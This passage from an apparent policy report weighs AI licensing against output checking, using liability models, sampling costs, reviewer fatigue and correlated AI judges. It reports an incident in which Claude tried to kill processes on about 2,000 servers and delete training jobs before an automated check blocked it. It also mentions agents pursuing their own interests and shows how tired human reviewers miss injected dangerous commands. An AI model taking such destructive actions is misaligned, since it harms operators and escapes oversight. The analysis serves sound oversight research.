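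The waiting period would apply to a model's use inside the company, which the American release reviews and China's filing system largely do not cover. It would give evaluators time to study a model before it influenced its successor, but it would also slow development considerably. If a developer produced a new generation every six months and could do no useful work on the next one during the wait, each cycle would take a third to a half longer. The actual delay would be shorter because staff could keep working with older models.

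Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, and an agreement among leading firms to slow down would normally raise antitrust concerns. But each firm may also fear losing ground if it slows down alone, and only a common rule would remove that fear. The charge of regulatory capture fits the plan's testing costs better than its waiting period. Fixed testing costs burden small companies most, while a waiting period triggered by a much stronger model would mainly hold back the leaders and give others time to catch up.

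Londoño and the Center for American Progress disagree about much else, but they share a concern about the June directive that also applies to the power to block training. Both want Congress to set the limits of such power. The Center would require officials to disclose any restriction and let courts review it, and would consider allowing Congress to overturn it. Amodei's company asked for something similar on the night it lost access to its own models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

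## When one approval is enough and when outputs must be checked

Amodei's plan would make AI developers pay for both an approval and continuing checks, but in some of the cases discussed so far, one of the two accounted for most of the effect. The table compares the cases by what the entry test covered, whether it predicted results, how fast the license holder could change, whether errors were visible, and who controlled the approval.

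| Case | Tested at entry | Did it predict results? | Speed of change | Were errors visible? | Who controlled the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midwives, 1900–1940 | Basic lessons, an exam or schooling | Deaths fell 7–8%, but supervision came with the license | Slow | Rarely, in one midwife's record | States and local health officials |
| New York teachers | Coursework and exams | Hardly at all | Slow | Partly, in yearly test scores | The state |
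| Home contractors | Exams, experience, fees | No clear gain in ratings | Slow | Poor finish yes, hidden faults no | The states |
| Uber drivers | Courses, fingerprints | Not consistently | Slow | Bad driving yes, rare crimes no | Cities, plus Uber's own check |
| Doctors | Medical exams | Modestly | Slow, over decades | Rarely, in one doctor's record | State medical boards |
| North Carolina dentists | Training and exams | Not measured | Slow | Often hidden from patients | Dentists elected by dentists |
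| Utah's prescription AI | 250 reviewed renewals per drug group | Not yet known | Any update | Partly, since doctors may lack the same facts | Two state agencies |
| AI medical devices | Mostly similarity to an older device | Weak evidence | Any update | Often hidden | The FDA |
| California's driverless cars | Test miles and a safety case | Missed Cruise's fault | Any update | Crashes yes, if companies report them | Two state agencies |
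| American AI models | Hacking ability | Unknown | Any update | Often hidden | Federal officials |
| Chinese chatbots | Unlawful content | Unknown | Any update | Partly, through complaints | The internet regulator |

Entry tests did the most good in occupations such as midwifery and medicine, where nobody could learn much from one practitioner's record. Licenses added little for teachers and Uber drivers, whose work produces results all the time.

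People also change slowly. A teacher certified in June is much the same teacher in September, but a company can replace an AI model overnight and keep its name. The people who control approval can also cause problems. North Carolina's dentists used their licensing board against competitors, and American officials have kept their standard for AI models secret. Outsiders who can inspect a system's outputs depend less on the approver's judgment.

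### How a model differs from a professional

Suppose 5% of the candidates who pass an entry test are unfit. In a profession of 1,000 people, about 50 license holders are unfit, and a client of one of them can get a second opinion from someone else. If a single model does all the work, there is a 5% chance that every client has an unfit adviser. The average risk is the same, but a second opinion from another copy of the model helps very little, because the copy has the same flaws.

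Updates can also make an approval out of date within months. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models play venture capitalist. Each test kept the startup's pitch the same and changed only the founder's gender, origin or university. The first audit, in September 2025, covered four models. A year later, their providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini had used to reach it. The fourth kept its name but had a different pattern of bias. It still favored founders from elite universities, but about a fifth less than before. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes, and gave less than they had promised in both cases that Facchini could check.

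New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year, so an employer there could rely on an audit of a model that no longer exists. Facchini could compare only one model with an earlier version under the same name, and one comparison is too few to show how often behavior changes between such versions. But every model in the study, old or new, favored founders from elite universities. A regulator could have used the audit of an older model to predict the direction of a new model's bias, but would have had to measure the size of the bias again.

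One remedy is to make the approval narrower. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that each certificate name the model version, its safety settings and how people access it, and that it lapse or drop to a lower grade when any of these changes materially. Aviation similarly has type ratings for particular kinds of aircraft in addition to the general pilot's certificate, as Lovén (2026) points out in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*.

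It is less clear whether the threat of losing a license would affect the model itself. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the usual incentives and penalties will work on AI agents, which act quickly, on a huge scale and for reasons people cannot interpret. An earlier draft of the paper (2025) found limited but growing evidence that agents pursue their own interests.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that AI agents will respond to penalties. They already change their plans when a tool is slow or a method fails, so they should also adapt if a fine or a seizure of assets gets in the way of their goals. But the law has to punish the right entity. In the article's example, Anna is blamed for everything her identical twin Betty does, and punishing Anna won't change Betty's behavior if Betty doesn't care about her. Similarly, suspending one copy of a model could fail to deter other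 copies if they have separate goals, or if they share a goal and can carry on without the suspended copy.

The article describes a simulation in which models respond to changing legal incentives, but this does not show that a real threat of suspension would make a model more careful. For now it is safer to assume that a license gives only the developer a reason to take care, and to monitor what the model does.

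In other ways AI is easier to examine than a person. Facchini's audits made 248,400 requests to the models, far more questions than any human candidate could answer. If that many independent cases produced no failures, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about one in 83,000. Facchini's cases were not independent, because they repeated a few startup pitches with different founders. An examiner with more distinct cases could get much closer to that figure.

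Software can also record every decision it makes, whereas a doctor's notes contain only what the doctor chose to write down, but somebody has to read the record. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, warn that no mature system yet exists for monitoring agents in the numbers companies now use. Most developers seem to rely on people instead. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 agent systems in use, which found that 74% depended mainly on human evaluation.

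### Regulation before harm and liability after it

A government can require licenses or set other safety rules before anyone is hurt, or it can make the responsible party pay afterward. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for all the harm, whether it might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

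Developers usually know more about their AI models than regulators do, which favors liability. Running costs may favor it too, because courts act only when something goes wrong, while a licensing agency must also review harmless systems. Two other factors favor regulation, because a small company could cause far more harm than it could pay for, and a person whom a model wrongly rejects for a job may never learn of the mistake.

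In Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, the last two problems become part of the company's own calculation. Under liability alone, a company chooses its spending on care, x, to make this sum as small as possible:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as the company's spending, x, rises, and h is the harm an accident does. The company pays only if someone sues, which happens with probability q, and it can never pay more than its assets, y. The best spending level for society would minimize x + p(x) × h instead.

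Suppose each error by an AI system does $200 of harm but only one victim in ten sues. The company then expects to pay $20 per error. It would buy a $1 check on each decision only if more than 5% of decisions were wrong, but the check would be worth its cost to society if more than 0.5% were wrong. At error rates between 0.5% and 5%, the company saves money by letting the errors through.

Regulation also has a weakness in the model, because the regulator cannot see how much harm each company might do and so sets one standard for all of them, based on the average risk. A rule that every developer must review 1% of outputs would be too strict for an app that sorts holiday photographs and too lax for one that calculates drug doses. Shavell therefore found that using both regulation and liability is generally best. The standard can be lower than it would be without liability, because the riskier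 companies will do more than it requires to avoid being sued. If suits are very rare or companies very poor, however, liability adds nothing, and safety depends entirely on the standard.

A license can therefore do more than require testing. It can require a company to keep records, which makes it easier for victims to trace an error and so increases q, and to carry insurance, which increases the amount the company can pay. Utah's insurance rule increases what a company can pay, whereas the limit on damages in Doctronic's original terms would have weakened the company's incentive to be careful.

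### What waiting, sampling and full checking cost

Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to decide one million small claims a month. Each error does $200 of harm, and a person can check a decision for $1. The approved version gets 0.1% of claims wrong. Just after approval, an update raises the error rate to 1%, and the next renewal is six months away.

If the insurer waits for the renewal, the system makes 10,000 errors a month, or 60,000 in all, and causes $12 million of harm. Checking every claim over the same period costs $6 million and prevents all of that harm, if the checks catch every error before it takes effect.

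A 1% sample means 10,000 checks a month. Reviewers would find two or three errors in a normal week and about 23 a week after the update. If the insurer set an alarm at ten errors in a week, it would get a false alarm about once a century, but the bad update would almost certainly trigger the alarm within its first week. The insurer would then go back to the old version.

| Policy over six months | Errors that take effect | Harm | Cost of checks | Total |
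|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for renewal | 60,000 | $12.0 million | $0 | $12.0 million |
| Sample 1%, then restore the old version | about 8,100 | $1.62 million | $0.06 million | $1.68 million |
| Check everything | 0 | $0 | $6.0 million | $6.0 million |

The old version would have done $1.2 million of harm without the update, so with sampling the bad update costs the insurer and its customers less than half a million dollars extra. This assumes the insurer can restore the old version. If the provider has retired it, as happened to two of Facchini's four models, the insurer must stop using the system or check every claim from then on. Checking every claim from the second week would bring the total to about $6.2 million.

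To find the break-even point, let e be the error rate, H the harm per error and c the cost of a check. Checking one output costs c and prevents e × H of harm on average. So checking every output pays when

e × H > c, or e > c / H = $1 / $200 = 0.5%.

The old version was below this rate and the new one is above it. Checking every decision costs $1 million a month. It would have prevented $200,000 of harm a month with the old version, and it prevents $2 million with the new one.

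Factory managers have long used the same rule. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) traces it to the quality expert W. Edwards Deming, who thought a factory should inspect either every incoming part or none. In Baudin's example, a supplier had three defects in its last million parts. If the factory inspects 260 parts from a delivery of 1,000, the chance that the delivery contains no defects rises only from 99.6% to 99.7%.

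As with Utah's prescription renewals, checking a sample protects few individual customers and is mainly useful for showing that the error rate has changed. Papadakis points out that Deming's rule assumes someone is monitoring the process continuously, so a factory must keep monitoring even when the rule calls for "no inspection". In several factories Papadakis studied, quality never became steady enough to end full inspection.

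Reviewing 10% of claims instead of 1% would catch the bad update within about a day and prevent roughly $360,000 of extra harm, but it would cost another $90,000 a month. It pays only if a bad update comes at least every four months. A cheaper plan is to review 10% for the first week after each update and 1% the rest of the time, which adds about $21,000 per update.

The insurer can find the problem before release, and with even less review, by running both versions on the same claims and letting only the old one make real decisions. Where the versions agree, the update cannot have made the decision worse, so reviewers need to check only the disagreements. If the versions disagree on 2% of claims, 100 disagreements will include about 45 more cases where only the new version is wrong than cases where only the old one is, whereas reviewers would expect to find one error in 100 ordinary claims.

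Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, developed a formal version of this method and tested it on 785 pairs of old and new models. Where an update needed human labels, the median was 327, compared with 2,906 when reviewers labeled cases at random. For 56% of the harmless updates, the versions disagreed so rarely that no human labels were needed. The method suits claims, which have a right answer, but Balachandran's guarantee does not cover open-ended text, where two versions almost never write the same words. To use the method, a company that buys its model from someone else also needs access to both versions at once.

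### Where output checks fail

Full checking looks good in the example partly because it assumes reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share d of the errors, a check prevents d × e × H of harm, so the break-even error rate becomes c / (d × H). If they catch half the errors, the break-even rate doubles to 1%.

Some errors also cause harm before anyone can review them, so the check has to come before the action. In one incident at Anthropic, the company's model Claude tried to shut down processes on roughly 2,000 server units and delete training jobs running on hundreds of chips. An automated check blocked the commands. A person reviewing 1% of commands the next morning would probably not have seen these, and could not have stopped them.

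In other work, nobody knows for years whether a decision was right. A startup may take a decade to succeed or fail, so Facchini could not have judged the models by their investment returns. Changing only the founder's university in the same pitch revealed one kind of error immediately. But a check like this finds only the errors that someone thought to look for, and it does not show whether the model picks good startups. When results take this long, the entry test and rules about how to do the work matter more, as they did for midwives' hygiene.

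#### Reviewers who tire or defer

The most direct recent evidence on tired reviewers comes from an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused a programming agent's commands. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, with a rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

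If reviewers catch 13.6% of errors, the insurer's break-even error rate rises from 0.5% to about 3.7%. Checking all the claims after the bad update would still cost $6 million, but reviewers would miss about 52,000 errors, bringing the total cost to $16.4 million, more than that of waiting six months and checking nothing. In the 1% sample, reviewers would notice about three errors in a week instead of 23, probably too few to trigger the alarm.

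Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to make the automated check the default for many of its customers. The testers also worked in a test environment, with nothing of their own to lose. However, the company's figures from real use are consistent with the result, with users approving 97% of such requests. But they rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which may mean that people pay more attention to a few important decisions than to a long series of small ones. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

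Even alert reviewers may defer to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

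Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors chose the right diagnosis 18 percentage points less often than the others (95% confidence interval 10 to 27). According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the advice, so the effect on those who read it was probably larger.

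Both experiments used far more wrong suggestions than a good system would make. That could have made the participants more suspicious than usual, or the early correct suggestions could have won the radiologists' trust. In both experiments, the reviewers saw the AI's answer before forming their own. Reviewers who have to record a decision first cannot defer in this way, but the check takes longer and costs more, so it is practical for a 1% sample and much less so for a million claims.

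#### AI reviewers that share the model's errors

An AI reviewer doesn't get bored, and Anthropic's reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than people did. But an AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the system it reviews. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models used as judges overrated weaker models, especially those from their own provider, because a judge marks wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones.

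Hiring reviewers from several companies helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. But the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. The number of independent judges to which a panel of n is equivalent is

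n / (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where r is the average correlation. For these three judges it is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Ten weaker open-weight judges, with a correlation of 0.21, were worth about 3.5.

Suppose the insurer uses two AI reviewers that each miss 10% of errors. If their misses were independent, 1% of errors would get past both, or 100 of the 10,000 that the updated system makes each month. If their misses had a correlation of 0.56, about 6% would get past both, or roughly 600. The second reviewer would still help, since one alone would miss 1,000, but an insurer that assumed independence would underestimate the remaining errors by a factor of six.

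Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, similarly found that nine models from seven families were worth about two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never have been wrong. Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be matters of opinion. This cannot explain everything, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even a judging model built to make decisions instead of writing text mostly erred on the same cases as language models.

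Hossain and colleagues found that mixing strong and weak AI judges provided more independent information, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right less often (91.5%) than the majority vote of three strong models (93.3%). They recommend measuring the judges' accuracy and shared mistakes on a small set of cases with trusted answers. The insurer could have people decide a few hundred claims without seeing any AI's answer, then compare their decisions with the AI reviewers' to find out what the reviewers miss.

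### A decision rule

The choice should be made separately for each kind of decision, because the average harm from an error can be low even when some errors do great harm. Suppose 20,000 of the insurer's million monthly claims concern urgent medical treatment, and an error on one of them does $10,000 of harm. Even at the old error rate of 0.1%, a check that catches every error costs $1 per claim and prevents an average of $10 of harm. Checking all 20,000 claims costs $20,000 a month and prevents about $200,000 of harm. For the other claims, checking a 1% sample is enough.

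For each kind of decision, a regulator or customer could proceed as follows.

1. Require an entry test if it predicts results in real use, or if it can cheaply rule out a serious known danger.
2. Check every output if d × e × H is greater than c. Use the catch rate that reviewers achieve with real errors hidden among their normal work, since the rate they expect of themselves is likely to be too high. If the harm is irreversible, do the check before the output takes effect.
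3. If full checking doesn't pay, review a random sample, and review more of it after each update. Decide in advance how many errors will trigger full checking or a return to the old version.
4. Rely on entry approval alone only if the test predicts results, the remaining errors cost less than checking for them, and neither the system nor its use will change. When either does change, the approval should lapse until someone has compared the new version with the old one.

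Few AI systems in this report meet the last condition. A fixed program that does one narrow task might, but Epic's sepsis model shows that unchanged software can still do badly on different patients. Under the rule, most systems therefore need both approval before release and checks on their outputs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement, in which people review overall results, watch for exceptions and approve individual decisions only when they involve a lot of money or a vulnerable person.

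The error rate should be measured on the work itself, because systems with similar test accuracy can need very different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

The developer should not choose H or d by itself, because it has reason to count only the harm it expects to pay for and to believe that its reviewers catch nearly everything. A regulator can correct for the uncounted harm by setting a minimum level of checking, and for overconfidence in the reviewers by slipping known errors into their queue.

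The rule doesn't help when a mistake would be catastrophic and neither tests nor reviewers can reliably recognize it. A very large H makes almost any check look worthwhile, but if d is close to zero, the check prevents almost nothing, and adding reviewers who miss the same mistakes won't change that. The developer then has to limit what the system can do, for example by denying it access to live equipment, or keep it out of that work until a test can detect the danger.
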